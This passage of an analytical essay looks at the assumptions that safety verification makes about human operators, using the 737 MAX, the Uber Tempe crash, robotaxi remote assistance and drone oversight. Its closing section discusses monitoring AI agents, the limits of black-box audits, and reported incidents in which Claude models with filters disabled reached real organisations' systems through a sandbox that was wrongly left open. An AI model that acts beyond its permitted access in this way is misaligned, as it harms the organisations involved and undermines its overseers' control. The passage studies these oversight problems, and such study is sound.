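Stronger assumptions also make proofs easier. If the pilot never sends a command, the drone stays inside its area even without a geofence, but a proof based on that assumption is useless to anyone who wants to fly the drone. A manufacturer has some incentive to assume a lot, because each extra assumption can save it engineering work and leaves the customer's staff with more to do.

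### Where engineers write the assumptions down

Road-vehicle engineers express their assumptions about drivers as ratings. Under ISO 26262, the international standard for the functional safety of road vehicles, they rate each hazard for severity, exposure (how often the situation arises) and controllability (how likely the driver or another road user is to avoid harm). Together, these ratings determine the Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL), which runs from A to D, with D requiring the most rigorous engineering.

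The table shows the result for a hazard with the highest severity and exposure ratings. The number of trials is the number of drivers who would all have to avoid harm in a test to demonstrate the rating with 95% confidence. It comes from the formula for a clean record in the previous section.

| Controllability | Share of people who can usually avoid harm | Clean trials needed | Safety level |
|---|---|---|---|
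| C1, simply controllable | 99% or more | 299 | ASIL B |
| C2, normally controllable | 90% or more | 29 | ASIL C |
| C3, difficult to control | Less than 90% | None | ASIL D |

A belief about drivers can lower the software's required safety level by two steps. If the belief is wrong, the software is less reliable than it should be for the hazard, even though it meets every requirement its engineers received.

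For automated driving, the corresponding assumption is a takeover time, the time a driver needs to resume control after the car requests it. UN Regulation No. 157, which covers automated lane-keeping systems, normally requires the car to wait at least ten seconds after the request before it starts a manoeuvre to stop safely. At 60 kilometres per hour, the car travels about 167 metres in that time. This contract is better than the one for the unblocked drone because the car has a fallback if the driver never responds.

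In aviation, the assumption is about how pilots respond when something fails. In one guide, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies aircraft in the United States, assumed that a pilot who feels unusual forces on the controls "will take immediate action" to relieve them.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed, Lion Air flight 610 in October 2018 and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 in March 2019, killing all 346 people on board. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) took part in both investigations. Its *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) compares what Boeing assumed about pilots with what the crews did.

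Both crashes involved the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), software that pushed the nose down by moving the stabiliser, the small horizontal wing at the tail. It acted in manual flight with the flaps retracted, when a reading from just one of the aircraft's two sensors showed that the nose was too high relative to the airflow. Pilots could stop or reverse the movement with switches on the control wheel, but if the reading stayed high, MCAS moved the stabiliser again five seconds later. To end the cycle, a pilot had to use two cutout switches that disconnected the stabiliser's motor.

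Boeing told the NTSB that it had made four assumptions when it assessed what would happen if MCAS acted by mistake:

- Pilots readily recognise the fault and can counter it with normal movements of the controls.
- Countering it takes no exceptional skill or strength.
- Pilots immediately relieve the extra force on the controls, for example by adjusting the stabiliser.
- Trained crews follow the procedures they have memorised.

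On this basis, Boeing classified the hazard as "major", a lower category than "hazardous" or "catastrophic". The classification determined how strict the requirements for design, procedures and training had to be.

#### Three seconds, four seconds or ten?

Accounts differ on the response time Boeing assumed. The US House Transportation Committee's investigation (2020) gives the figure in federal guidelines as four seconds, while the Indonesian accident report, as quoted by AirInsight, gives three seconds. Both may be right, because ThePrint describes the assumption as one second to recognise the failure and three more to react.

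Boeing had evidence against this assumption years before the crashes. In a 2012 simulator test, one of its test pilots took more than ten seconds to diagnose and respond to a mistaken MCAS activation, and called the condition "catastrophic". Fortune (2020) reports that an employee described the reaction time as long in an email that November. According to CBS News, six internal reports recorded the result over several years, but the FAA and the airlines never learned of it. The House committee's report concedes that Boeing was not required to share the result, as Business Jet Traveler notes, and argues for a disclosure requirement.

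A single response slower than four seconds is enough to refute the claim that every pilot responds within that time, though it is weak evidence about the average pilot. A company's test pilot also probably knows the aircraft better than most pilots do.

A delayed response left the pilot with much more stabiliser movement to undo. According to AirlineRatings, MCAS could move the stabiliser by 2.5 degrees at low speed, and its first movement on the Lion Air flight lasted ten seconds. If it moved at a steady rate, a pilot who responded after four seconds would have had to undo about one degree, compared with the full 2.5 degrees after ten seconds.

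Three crews faced the fault in service, and each responded differently:

| Flight | Response | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Lion Air, the flight before the accident | The crew countered several movements, then used the cutout switches, 3 minutes 40 seconds after the problem began according to ThePrint | Landed safely |
| Lion Air 610 | The crew countered more than 20 movements over six minutes, but did not fully counter the last few | 189 people died |
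| Ethiopian Airlines 302 | The captain partly countered the first nine-second movement about three seconds after it ended, and the crew later used the cutout switches | 157 people died |

The NTSB concluded that none of these responses matched Boeing's assumptions, and it faulted Boeing's assessment for leaving out the other cockpit alerts. When Boeing tested pilots in the simulator, it moved the stabiliser as MCAS would but did not simulate the faulty sensor that could cause that movement. On the real flights, the sensor also set off the stick shaker, which vibrates the control column to warn of a stall, and alerts that the airspeed and altitude readings disagreed. The Daily Herald quotes Dana Schulze, the NTSB's director of aviation safety, as saying, "That's the actual scenario that never got evaluated in the simulator."

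Pilots were also largely unaware that MCAS existed, according to the House committee. The Indonesian report, as quoted by AirInsight, finds that the Lion Air crew reacted to the growing force on the control column rather than to MCAS itself. Because they pulled on the column first, the report considers their slower use of the stabiliser switches understandable. It concludes that the assumptions about the crew's response "turned out to be incorrect", as quoted by AirlineRatings. Boeing has since acknowledged that the response times it assumed were incorrect, according to CBS News.

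#### What could a verifier have found without studying pilots?

A verifier could have found much of the problem by examining the machine alone. Feeding a false high reading into a model of MCAS produces a trace in which the nose goes down, the pilot corrects it, and five seconds later the nose goes down again. AirlineRatings reports that Boeing did not examine repeated activations or the full 2.5 degrees of movement in the simulator. The machine also produces the other alerts, so a verifier could have listed everything that one faulty sensor sets off.

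The verifier could also have calculated how long a pilot has before the aircraft becomes hard to recover. Determining whether pilots respond within that time requires evidence about pilots, including what they have learned about MCAS and how they choose between several alarms. Boeing tested real pilots in a simulator, but in an easier situation than the crews later faced.

The Ethiopian flight also makes it hard to say which side broke the contract. The crew used the cutout switches, as the procedure required, but by then the stabiliser was forcing the nose down. Aviation Week's *Boeing Aware Of Pilot-Response Issues During MAX Certification, Report Finds* reports that the load on the stabiliser then made it difficult to adjust by hand, and that the crew switched the motor back on. The pilots failed to meet the assumption if the first few seconds are decisive, but one can reply that the procedure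 is decisive, and that they followed its main step and the aircraft did not recover.

### The Uber crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo with Uber's own automated driving system, and an operator sat in the driver's seat to take over in an emergency. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the last seconds from the car's data and an inward-facing camera.

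| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Automated driving system | Operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Detects the pedestrian and classifies her as a vehicle | Has just looked down |
| 5.2 to 2.5 | About 45 | Changes the classification several times between "vehicle", "other" and "bicycle" | Looking down |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | Finds an unknown object partly in its lane and plans to steer around it | Looking down |
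| 1.2 | 43.2 | Classifies her as a bicycle in its path, recognises an emergency and withholds braking for one second | Looks up about 1 second before impact |
| 0.2 | 40.5 | Sounds an alert and plans to slow down gradually | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | 39.0 | Disengages | Starts to steer left |

The operator braked 0.7 seconds after the impact.

The system discarded an object's earlier positions whenever it changed the object's classification, so it repeatedly lost track of where the pedestrian was heading. Its designers had also not accounted for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk.

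Uber had deliberately limited the car's braking to prevent violent stops for false alarms. If avoiding a collision required deceleration above 7 metres per second squared, or braking that built up faster than 5 metres per second squared each second, the car took no evasive action for one second. This gave the system time to check the hazard or the operator time to take over, but the car did not alert the operator when the delay began. If the maximum permitted braking could no longer prevent the crash after that second, the car sounded an alert and slowed only gradually, because Uber had not designed it to brake hard just to reduce the force of an impact.

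Removing the one-second delay would not by itself have saved the pedestrian. The car was about 22 metres away 1.2 seconds before impact. If it had started braking then, within Uber's limit on how quickly braking could build up, it would have hit the pedestrian at 32 to 35 miles per hour instead of 39, according to a rough calculation.

#### The contract with the operator

Uber relied on the assumption that the car could drive safely on public roads as long as an attentive operator took over in emergencies. The car left a curve 3.9 seconds before impact, and the NTSB calculated that the operator could have stopped it by braking fully within the next 1.9 seconds. She would therefore have had to notice the danger before the car did, since she needed to brake about two seconds before impact and the car recognised the emergency only 1.2 seconds before.

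The NTSB nevertheless concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had enough time to see the pedestrian and respond, with two to four seconds to do so. But this operator was streaming a television show on her phone throughout the trip. She spent 34% of the time that the car was moving on public roads looking down towards where she had put the phone. In the last three minutes she looked down 23 times, and seven of those glances lasted at least three seconds. On an earlier lap, she had looked down for 26.5 seconds straight on the same stretch of road.

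The NTSB named the vehicle operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause of the crash. It also found that Uber's test division had assessed risks inadequately, supervised operators ineffectively and lacked measures against their complacency. It traced all three problems to an inadequate safety culture. The division had no safety department, no formal safety plan and no manager whose sole job was to assess the risks of testing.

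About five months before the crash, Uber reduced the crew of each car from two people to one, which let it put more cars on the road. The second person had labelled events on a laptop, and a new tablet made that job simple enough for the driver to do alone. But the second person had also helped watch the road, and their presence had reminded the driver to pay attention. The NTSB found that the change removed a layer of safety and gave the remaining operator more to do.

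#### What was visible from outside?

A tester with a dummy and a bicycle could have found most of the machine's faults on a closed track. After the crash, Britain's Thatcham Research ran such a test on a standard Volvo of the same model, which avoided the dummy or slowed considerably before hitting it. Volvo also simulated 20 variations of the pedestrian's movements, assuming perfect sensors. Its standard emergency braking prevented the collision in 17 and cut the impact speed to below 10 miles per hour in the other three. Uber had switched Volvo's system off during automated driving because its radars and Volvo's could interfere with each other and the brakes had no rule for handling conflicting commands.

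Uber would have learned little about its braking rule from such tests, because its engineers had designed the rule. Uber accepted the rule's weakness because it counted on the operator, and testing the car could not show whether relying on the operator was reasonable.

The operator's records would not have shown whether she was attentive either. She had completed three weeks of training, driven the route 73 times in automated mode, received a performance award and never been disciplined. Uber's cars had driven the route about 50,000 times before the crash, but this is also poor evidence of attentiveness, because a trip where nothing goes wrong ends safely even if the operator is watching television.

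Uber had evidence that its assumption was false. Between April 2017 and February 2018, managers who checked camera footage caught 18 operators breaking the ban on phones. Nine received more training and nine lost their jobs. The real number of offenders was probably higher, because managers rarely checked footage, and usually only after someone reported a problem. Investigators found no sign that anyone had reviewed footage of the operator in the Tempe crash.

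Her gaze was visible on camera, so a verifier who counted the camera as part of the interface could have discovered her inattention without a theory of why it happened. Knowing about people would have given the verifier a reason to look there. According to research the NTSB cites, people are very poor at monitoring automation for failures, and they get worse as failures become rarer. The premise about people can therefore fail because engineers have improved the machine, as with the pilots in the previous section who paid less attention to a safer drone.

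### Can engineers test and monitor the assumption?

Supporters of contracts can reply that both disasters involved bad assumptions and poor checks, and that writing an assumption down makes it possible to check. *Formalizing and Guaranteeing Human-Robot Interaction* argues that explicit assumptions expose the limits of a guarantee and help engineers design systems that degrade gracefully when an assumption fails. Boeing's four-second assumption supports this point. Because it was a number, investigators could compare it with measured times, which they could not have done with a general confidence in well-trained pilots.

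A test has to reproduce the conditions in which the assumption matters. Uber trained its operators on a closed course with motorised dummies that stepped into the road, and they had to pass a driving test. But trainees who expect a dummy watch for it. The test showed that they could respond to a pedestrian, but the contract depended on them to keep watching through months of uneventful driving.

People's behaviour also changes after the test. *Formalizing and Guaranteeing Human-Robot Interaction* notes that operators become less cautious as they get used to a machine, for example by cutting corners and passing closer to obstacles.

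Medical devices have the same problem. *Socio-technical co-Design for accountable autonomous software* (Banerjee, Lamrani and colleagues, 2021) discusses an insulin pump that adjusts its dose automatically. In clinical studies, the pump spent 95% of the time in automatic mode, but in everyday life several users kept it there less than 60% of the time. Some users also report "phantom" meals, which they have not eaten, to make the pump deliver more insulin. The pump cannot detect whether a meal was real, and the extra dose can cause dangerously low blood sugar. The manufacturer had tested the pump with real patients, but the results did not carry over to people using it for their own purposes.

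Monitoring can detect such changes, but as in the low-battery example, the assumption has to fail early enough to leave time for a fallback. For the drone without a block, monitoring for "forward" at the edge helps little, because that command takes the drone outside.

Uber began monitoring its operators' attention when it resumed testing in December 2018. If an operator looks away from the road for several seconds, a camera system sounds a chime and sends a report to a supervisor, who examines the video. With a three-second limit, the chime would have sounded about three seconds before the Tempe impact, leaving the operator roughly one second to look up and brake. The system would have been more useful earlier in the trip, when repeated long glances away from the road would have alerted a supervisor. But it detects only where operators are looking, and they can stare at the road while thinking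 about something else.

Uber also made the contract less demanding. It restored the second crew member, limited time in the driver's seat to four hours per shift and reduced the top testing speed from 45 to 25 miles per hour. It left Volvo's emergency braking switched on and removed the one-second delay. In Uber's own simulation of the crash, newer software started braking more than four seconds before the original impact and avoided the collision without the operator's help. The NTSB found that the changes to staffing and monitoring only begin to address the oversight failures.

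By the time the FAA allowed the 737 MAX to fly again in November 2020, Boeing had altered MCAS to compare both angle-of-attack sensors and to act only once each time that angle became too high. Pilots also had to complete new simulator training. These changes leave less for a pilot to do when a sensor fails, but they don't show how quickly an ordinary crew responds to a confusing set of alarms.

The NTSB recommended that the FAA make manufacturers consider every alert that could accompany a failure, for the 737 MAX and for all other airliners certified in the United States. It also asked the FAA to develop validated methods for testing assumptions about pilots and then require manufacturers to use them. In 2002, a joint study by the FAA and industry had reported that no method existed for estimating how likely people were to make errors with a particular design, and had called for better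 ways to validate assumptions about human responses. The NTSB thought more rigorous methods had probably become available by 2019, but found that certification still did not require them for functions such as MCAS.

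## What is lost when the verifier cannot see the people?

Suppose two military units fly the same surveillance drone. In the first, an officer reads each flight plan, compares its boundary with the official map, and considers whether the mission justifies filming the people below before granting or refusing authorisation. In the second, a clerk approves every plan without reading it. If the planners in both units submit only sound plans, the officer has no reason to refuse any, and the two units' logs are identical.

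| Time | Log entry in both units | First unit | Second unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 09:40 | Boundary loaded | The planner submits the plan | The planner submits the plan |
| 09:55 | Authorised | The officer has studied the plan for 15 minutes | The clerk comes back from a break and clicks "approve" |
| 10:00 | Take-off | The motor lock opens | The motor lock opens |

### The indistinguishability argument

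An outside check is any procedure that takes traces as its input and gives a verdict.

1. If two organisations produce the same traces, the check receives the same input from both.
2. The same input leads to the same verdict. (If the check involves chance, each verdict is equally likely for both.)
3. Suppose a claim such as "someone considers every flight before approving it" is true of one organisation and false of the other. Any verdict the check gives on this claim will then be wrong for one of them.

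So an outside check cannot verify anything on which the two units differ. The proofs with an unrestricted operator have this limitation because they hold for every crew and therefore contain no information about any particular one.

The argument depends on the traces being the same. Here the recorded logs match, but the possible traces differ because the officer would refuse a bad plan and the clerk would approve it. A verifier can use this difference without modelling anyone.

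A verifier can check whether an officer is properly reviewing plans by counting refusals. If 2% of plans should be refused and the officer refuses all of them, the chance of 149 approvals in a row is just under 5%, so a run that long would be suspicious. But the verifier needs to know the 2% figure, which depends on how good the planners are. In a unit with excellent planners, a long run of approvals is no evidence against the officer.

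The verifier could also submit a test plan whose boundary crosses a restricted zone. The officer would refuse it and the clerk would approve it, so the verifier could tell the units apart with a single test. But the clerk's unit could pass this test by giving the clerk software that compares each boundary with the official map. The unit would then refuse every such plan, still without anyone considering whether a mission is worth flying. The verifier can invent harder tests, but only about things that appear in a plan. No test plan can check, for example, whether the officer would refuse a flight after hearing at breakfast that a funeral will take place under the route.

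Each new test or log entry therefore separates some organisations that looked alike before, and leaves others that still look alike.

### What does the entry "authorised" leave out?

The verifier first loses the ability to tell whether human oversight is real. An authorisation is meant to give someone the chance to stop a flight for a good reason. In the second unit, it only adds 15 minutes to the process and a name to the record, but a verifier would still report that both units had authorised 100% of their flights. Real oversight is hard to identify partly because specialists have not agreed on what to look for. According to *Keeping an Eye on AI*, notions of human oversight lack a common foundation.

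The log also does not show who made the decision. It identifies a user account, and a digital signature identifies a key, but a deputy may have borrowed the officer's password, or a script may approve requests every morning. Even if the officer clicked the button, a commander may have made the decision by ordering staff to approve everything that week.

It is equally hard to learn why something failed. Suppose that in both units a wrong boundary takes the drone through a restricted zone. In the first, the officer had compared the plan with an out-of-date map, so the remedy is to keep the maps current. In the second, nobody had checked the plan, so new maps would not help.

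#### Who is responsible?

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for cases in which people blame a human operator who had little control over an automated system. Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the passengers, the nearest operator takes the blame, which protects the reputation of the technology and the company behind it.

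A verifier who relies on logs is likely to create one. In the second unit, the clerk's approval is the last human act before take-off, and the log records it with a name and a time. The log does not mention the manager who gave the clerk 200 requests a day and no training in how to assess them. The clerk may still deserve some blame for approving plans unread, but the log does not contain enough information to decide how to divide it. After the Tempe crash, investigators could connect the operator's inattention with Uber's staffing and supervision because they examined the company as well as the car's data.

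#### Will the good record last?

The two units have equally good records only because their planners submit sound plans. Suppose the planners change and 2% of the new plans are faulty. If the first unit's officer catches 90% of the faulty plans and the second unit catches none, the formula *h*(1 − *r*) gives two faulty flights in 1,000 for the first unit and 20 for the second. The verifier could not have predicted this difference from the earlier logs.

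A heavier workload has the opposite effect on the gap. An officer with twice as many plans to read may start to skim, while the clerk has no reading to cut back on. The first unit is therefore safer, but its safety depends more on conditions the verifier cannot see.

### Meaningful human control

Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed a philosophical account of meaningful human control in 2018. They gave two necessary conditions, which *Meaningful human control* (2021), a paper on putting the account into practice, states roughly as follows:

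- **Tracking:** the system, including its people, responds to the human moral reasons that are relevant in the circumstances.
- **Tracing:** at least one person who designs or interacts with the system has a proper moral and technical understanding of its behaviour, capabilities and possible effects, and the system's behaviour is traceable to that understanding.

*Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) explains that the original account defines tracking by what would have happened if the reasons had been different. A record of what did happen is therefore weak evidence of tracking, and a verifier has to vary the reasons and see whether the behaviour changes.

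How far a verifier can do this depends on the reason. Giulio Mecacci and Santoni de Sio distinguish proximal reasons from distal ones. Proximal reasons are close in time to an action and narrow in content, such as an intention to brake now. Distal reasons include the wider purpose of a journey. For the drone, a proximal reason is that the pilot wants it back. The earlier proof that the drone moves inwards after every "back" command covers this reason. A distal reason might be to find smugglers without filming families at home.

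*Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* notes that a system can track proximal reasons perfectly and still fail to track distal ones, as when a drone obeys every command from a pilot who is spying on a neighbour. The paper also reports an argument that the reasons that count are those that ought to guide the action, whatever the motives of the person in charge. On that view, proving that a system obeys commands does little to establish meaningful control, because obedience to the wrong reasons does not meet the condition for it.

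Tracing is even harder to verify, because the interface does not show what people understand. A verifier can confirm that the officer holds a certificate, but not that the officer knows how much the camera records from 100 metres. The condition also requires only one suitable person, who may be a designer. The second unit might therefore satisfy it through someone other than the clerk, such as a planner who understands both the drone and the people it films. To find out, the verifier would have to search the organisation for that person.

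| What the verifier wants to know | Example | Can an outside check establish it? |
|---|---|---|
| Does the drone follow immediate intentions? | It moves inwards after "back" | Yes, by proof or test |
| Does the unit respond to a moral reason that appears in the plan? | It refuses a route over a hospital | Partly, with test plans |
| Does it respond to a reason that is not in the plan? | It refuses because of a funeral | No |
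| Does someone understand the drone and its effects? | The officer knows what the camera will record | No, someone has to question the officer |

Good results on the first rows cannot make up for a failure on the last. According to the 2018 account, as quoted in *The Journal of Prompt-Engineered (Moral) Philosophy* (2025), a system that is not traceable to some person's understanding and endorsement is not under meaningful human control, however intelligent and responsive to reasons it is.

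Researchers who try to measure meaningful control look at more than behaviour. *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (2026), a study of partially automated driving, combines behavioural measures with questionnaires and drivers' own accounts. A driver can feel in control of a car without being so, but these answers are still evidence about the person that steering data alone may not provide.

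### The framing trap

In *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems* (2019), Andrew Selbst, danah boyd and colleagues described a related mistake, the "framing trap", which is failing to model the whole system over which a social requirement such as fairness is supposed to hold. One of their examples is software that estimates how likely a defendant is to reoffend. Even if the scores are fair, the court may still treat people unfairly, because judges decide what to do with the scores.

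Suppose the software flags 20% of the defendants in each of two groups as high risk, and judges detain only flagged defendants. If judges detain 90% of the flagged defendants in one group and 50% in the other, the court detains 18% of the first group and 10% of the second, but a verifier who tests only the software would find that it treats the groups equally.

The same thing happens if a verifier tests the requirement "every flight is subject to human oversight" on the motor lock. Oversight is a requirement on the whole unit, and the second unit fails it even if its lock works perfectly.

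The Glass Box method offers some protection against this, because stakeholders have to write down that an authorisation "counts as" oversight in a given context, and anyone who knows about the clerk can then object. The observation stage will not reveal the problem, however, because it tests whether the authorisation exists and doesn't check that it amounts to oversight.

### Remote assistance for robotaxis

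Outsiders can count robotaxi crashes, but they know much less about the remote staff who help the cars when they get stuck or encounter a confusing situation. On 3 February 2026, US Senator Edward Markey sent seven companies 14 questions about these staff. Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that at a Senate hearing the next day, Waymo's chief safety officer revealed that some of its remote assistants work in the Philippines.

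Aurora (2026), which makes driverless trucks, and the other six companies replied in February and March. Their letters cover where the staff work and what authority they have.

| Company | Location of remote staff | What they may do |
|---|---|---|
| Aurora | Texas and Pennsylvania | Give information or advice |
| May Mobility | Michigan | Suggest driving choices or approve those the car proposes |
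| Motional | Nevada | Approve the car's plan or suggest another path |
| Nuro | United States | Give limited, structured input |
| Tesla | Texas and California | Change the car's path and, as a last resort, drive it at up to 10 mph |
| Waymo | Arizona, Michigan and two cities in the Philippines | Give advice, and in rare cases prompt a stopped car to move at 2 mph |
| Zoox | United States | Assess the scene or suggest a path |

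Waymo adds in its letter that nobody had used the 2 mph function outside training, and that only a specialist team in the United States may use it or handle the more complex emergencies.

#### What do the staff numbers show?

Waymo was the only company to give a staffing figure in these letters. It has about 70 remote assistants on duty worldwide at any time, roughly half of them in the Philippines. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports this alongside a fleet of 3,000 vehicles that provide over 400,000 rides a week. That is about 43 vehicles per assistant on duty, though the ratio will be different if only cars on the road at a given moment are counted. Waymo keeps its own ratio of operators to vehicles confidential.

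These numbers are very weak evidence of how much the cars depend on people. Seventy assistants on duty around the clock work a total of 11,760 hours a week, or one hour for every 34 rides. Waymo describes a typical interaction as lasting only seconds. If each interaction took 30 seconds, the staff could answer up to 3.5 requests per ride. The published figures therefore fit both a fleet that almost never needs help and one that needs it several times on every trip.

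All seven companies refused to disclose how often staff step in, according to the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey's *Remote Back Seat Operators*. Waymo reasonably argues that raw counts would mislead, because its cars resolve the vast majority of their requests before anyone answers. But a company could publish the share of requests that changed what the car did, which the senator had also asked for. Motional's letter doesn't show how often staff step in either. It reports that unusual stationary obstacles fell from about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 to about 6% now, but the total number of interactions could have gone up or down.

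Most of this information exists. Waymo logs every interaction, Aurora links each session to a named user's account, and May Mobility records its assistants' screens. Outsiders cannot see it because the companies keep it confidential, but a law could change that. The senator's report has led to one proposal, a bill announced by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey. It includes reporting requirements and sets standards for the staff's location, their qualifications and the delay in their connection to the car. Location, licences and delays are easy to check. The reporting requirements might reveal more about how much the cars rely on people, depending on what companies have to report.

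#### The school bus in Austin

Even a complete log would leave some questions open. The NTSB's preliminary report *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes an incident in Austin, Texas, on 12 January 2026. An empty Waymo car stopped for a school bus that was picking up children with its red lights flashing and stop arms out. The car sent remote assistance the question, "is this a school bus with active signals?" An assistant in Michigan answered "No", and the car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out. Nobody was hurt. Five other passenger cars also passed the bus illegally.

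The trace contains the question, the answer and the movement of the car, but not the reason for the answer. The assistant may have looked too quickly, misread the question, seen a poor or outdated image, or taken a cue from the other cars going past. Each calls for a different remedy, and the NTSB is still investigating the cause.

In the report, the senator asks whether this assistant held a US driving licence and whether a slow connection played a part. Both questions are sensible, but the report's main criticism of Waymo, that it uses overseas staff, does not explain this mistake, because the assistant worked in Michigan.

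It is also unclear who decided to pass the bus. Waymo says that its staff only give advice, which the software can reject, so formally the software decided. But the software had stopped correctly, and it moved off after a person gave it a wrong answer. If investigators blame the assistant alone, they risk creating a moral crumple zone around someone who was answering one yes-or-no question remotely. They may overlook problems with how Waymo trains its staff or words its questions if they blame only the software. Waymo had already recalled the software of 3,067 vehicles in December 2025, after earlier incidents with school buses.

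The case also shows that the formula *h*(1 − *r*) accounts for the hazards that people catch but omits the ones they add.

#### The San Francisco blackout

A power cut in San Francisco in December 2025 showed how quickly a good record can lose its value. Thubron's *Tesla says its US-based robotaxi support is better than Waymo's Philippines team* describes how Waymo's cars sent so many requests that they overwhelmed its remote assistance. Groups of cars stood motionless at junctions, and Infobae's *El vacío regulatorio que te permite viajar gratis en Waymo* (2026) reports that more than 60 cars were stranded. In May 2026, the California Public Utilities Commission, which decides whether robotaxi companies may charge for rides, asked Waymo for details of how it handles emergencies.

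Crash statistics from ordinary days could not have revealed this limit, because there were enough people on those days to answer requests. A verifier who knew the number of assistants and the usual rate of requests could at least have estimated how large a surge the staff could handle.

Regulators can sometimes act on a system's behaviour alone, without knowing about the staff behind it. Land Line's *California to Waymo* (2026) reports that in November 2026 the California Department of Motor Vehicles banned Waymo's cars from the state's freeways because they had repeatedly driven into active construction zones. The ban lasts until Waymo demonstrates that it has taken effective action, and judging whether it has may require more information about the cause.

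### Can a forum tell the two units apart?

Verdiesen and colleagues have a reply to much of this. Their norms also apply to people, whose checks and approvals leave observable records, so they do not rely on flight logs alone. Verdiesen maintains that one can rely on such observable elements before and during deployment. At the review stage, a forum can question the people involved.

The records help less than the questions. If a unit required a written reason for each authorisation, the officer would write one, but the clerk would soon find a sentence that fits every plan and paste it in. If the unit also logged how long each plan stayed open on the screen, the clerk could leave the plan open without reading it. These records make pretending more work, which may be enough to discourage it, but they do not make the two units distinguishable in principle.

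Questions work better. A forum could ask why the officer accepted a route that passes close to a school, and what alternatives the planner had offered. The officer can answer, but the clerk cannot, having never seen the route. The reply succeeds by opening the black box. The forum learns something about how a person decided, which the observation stage had left out.

The clerk could still read the plan on the morning of the hearing, so the forum should ask soon after the flight and without warning. The forum also needs an occasion to ask. Neither unit has a violation in its log, so a forum that meets only after a violation will never question either of them, and the clerk can go on approving plans unread until a faulty one arrives.

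Random questioning would solve the second problem. Suppose the forum picks 20 of a unit's authorisations at random and can always tell whether someone had read the plan. The forum would catch the clerk at the first question. An officer who skips one plan in ten would have about an 88% chance of being caught at least once, because the chance that the officer had read all 20 plans is 0.9²⁰, or about 12%. The framework allows such a procedure but does not require it.

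The forum also depends on the organisation's cooperation. Waymo reports that the certification company TÜV SÜD audited its remote assistance in 2025, visiting for several days to watch training and daily operations. An auditor in the control room can notice a great deal that isn't in any log. Waymo agreed to that visit, but a defence ministry may refuse one.

### The UN talks on autonomous weapons

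States have been discussing human control over autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the 1980 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. The treaty's Seventh Review Conference ended in Geneva on 21 November 2026 without a binding rule. According to News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026), the states gave a group of government experts two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be legally binding. UN Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted a binding instrument concluded by the end of 2026.

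Khaama Press's *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* reports that about 100 countries supported binding rules within a fairly short time, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the plan. The talks were held under a convention that works by consensus, so one objection can block a decision. A month earlier, in a UN General Assembly committee where no state has a veto, 163 states had backed a call for negotiations.

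The proposals differ in how easily an outsider could verify them. News' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) reports that Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of campaign groups, wants to prohibit both weapons that target people and weapons that humans cannot meaningfully control. Whether a weapon is built to target people depends largely on the machine, so inspectors with access to its software and target data could try to find out, although a later update might change the answer.

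Whether humans meaningfully control the weapon also depends on the people. A state could show inspectors a log in which an officer had approved every strike, and the inspectors would be in the same position as the verifier with the two drone units. Outsiders now often have even less evidence. A News notes that public information does not always establish how far humans were involved in a particular attack.

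## How does this apply to AI agents run by a company?

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools, such as a web browser or a command line, so it can carry out a task over many steps. A company's staff write the agent's instructions, choose its tools and decide which computers it may reach. In 2026, agents from several AI companies got into other organisations' systems. Some of the reasons appear in the record of the agents' actions, but only people inside the companies knew the others.

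### The layers of an agent

The technical layer consists of the model, its tools, the automated filters that block dangerous requests, and the sandbox, a computing environment that should keep the agent away from other machines. The socio-technical layer is the staff who set permissions, build test environments and answer alerts, including staff at outside contractors. Regulators, courts and outside evaluators make up the governance layer. The drone's three controls have close counterparts:

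| Drone | Agent | People behind the agent's control |
|---|---|---|
| Geofence | Sandbox that blocks connections to outside machines | Engineers who configure the network, sometimes at a partner company |
| Take-off authorisation | Permission to start a run or use a tool | Staff who choose the tools and decide whether the filters are on |
| Data review | Transcript of the agent's actions | Staff who read transcripts and answer alerts |

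A transcript often includes reasoning that the model writes out as it works, so it can contain more than a flight log, but it still contains little about the staff.

### What can an outsider verify?

With a complete action log, an outsider can check a safety property such as "the agent never connects to a machine outside the test environment". A single forbidden connection shows that the agent violated the property. The outsider also needs a list of the permitted machines, which has to come from the staff.

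Companies rarely hand over their logs, so most outsiders can only send requests to the public version of a model and examine the answers. Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, call this black-box access. They point out that a finite number of requests can reveal a failure but, without further assumptions, cannot guarantee that there are none. A developer who knows the test questions can also train the model to answer them well without fixing the underlying flaw.

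A tester with black-box access also cannot study the model and its filters separately. If a public model refuses to attack a website, the refusal may come from the model or from a filter. This matters for the incidents of 2026, because companies had switched off some of the usual filters to measure what the models could do. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, says the safeguards on its public models would have blocked the behaviour in its own incidents. A tester could check that claim through the public interface, but would learn little about how the same models behave inside the company without the filters.

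### Three breaches at Anthropic

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes how Claude models gained unauthorised access to the systems of three real organisations. The models were doing exercises in which they had to find a hidden piece of information on a fictional company's network. Their instructions described the test environment as a simulation without internet access, but it was connected to the internet because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the outside partner that provided it.

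| What the action record showed | What only knowledge of the organisations explained |
|---|---|
| The models reached real systems | A misunderstanding had left the internet connection open |
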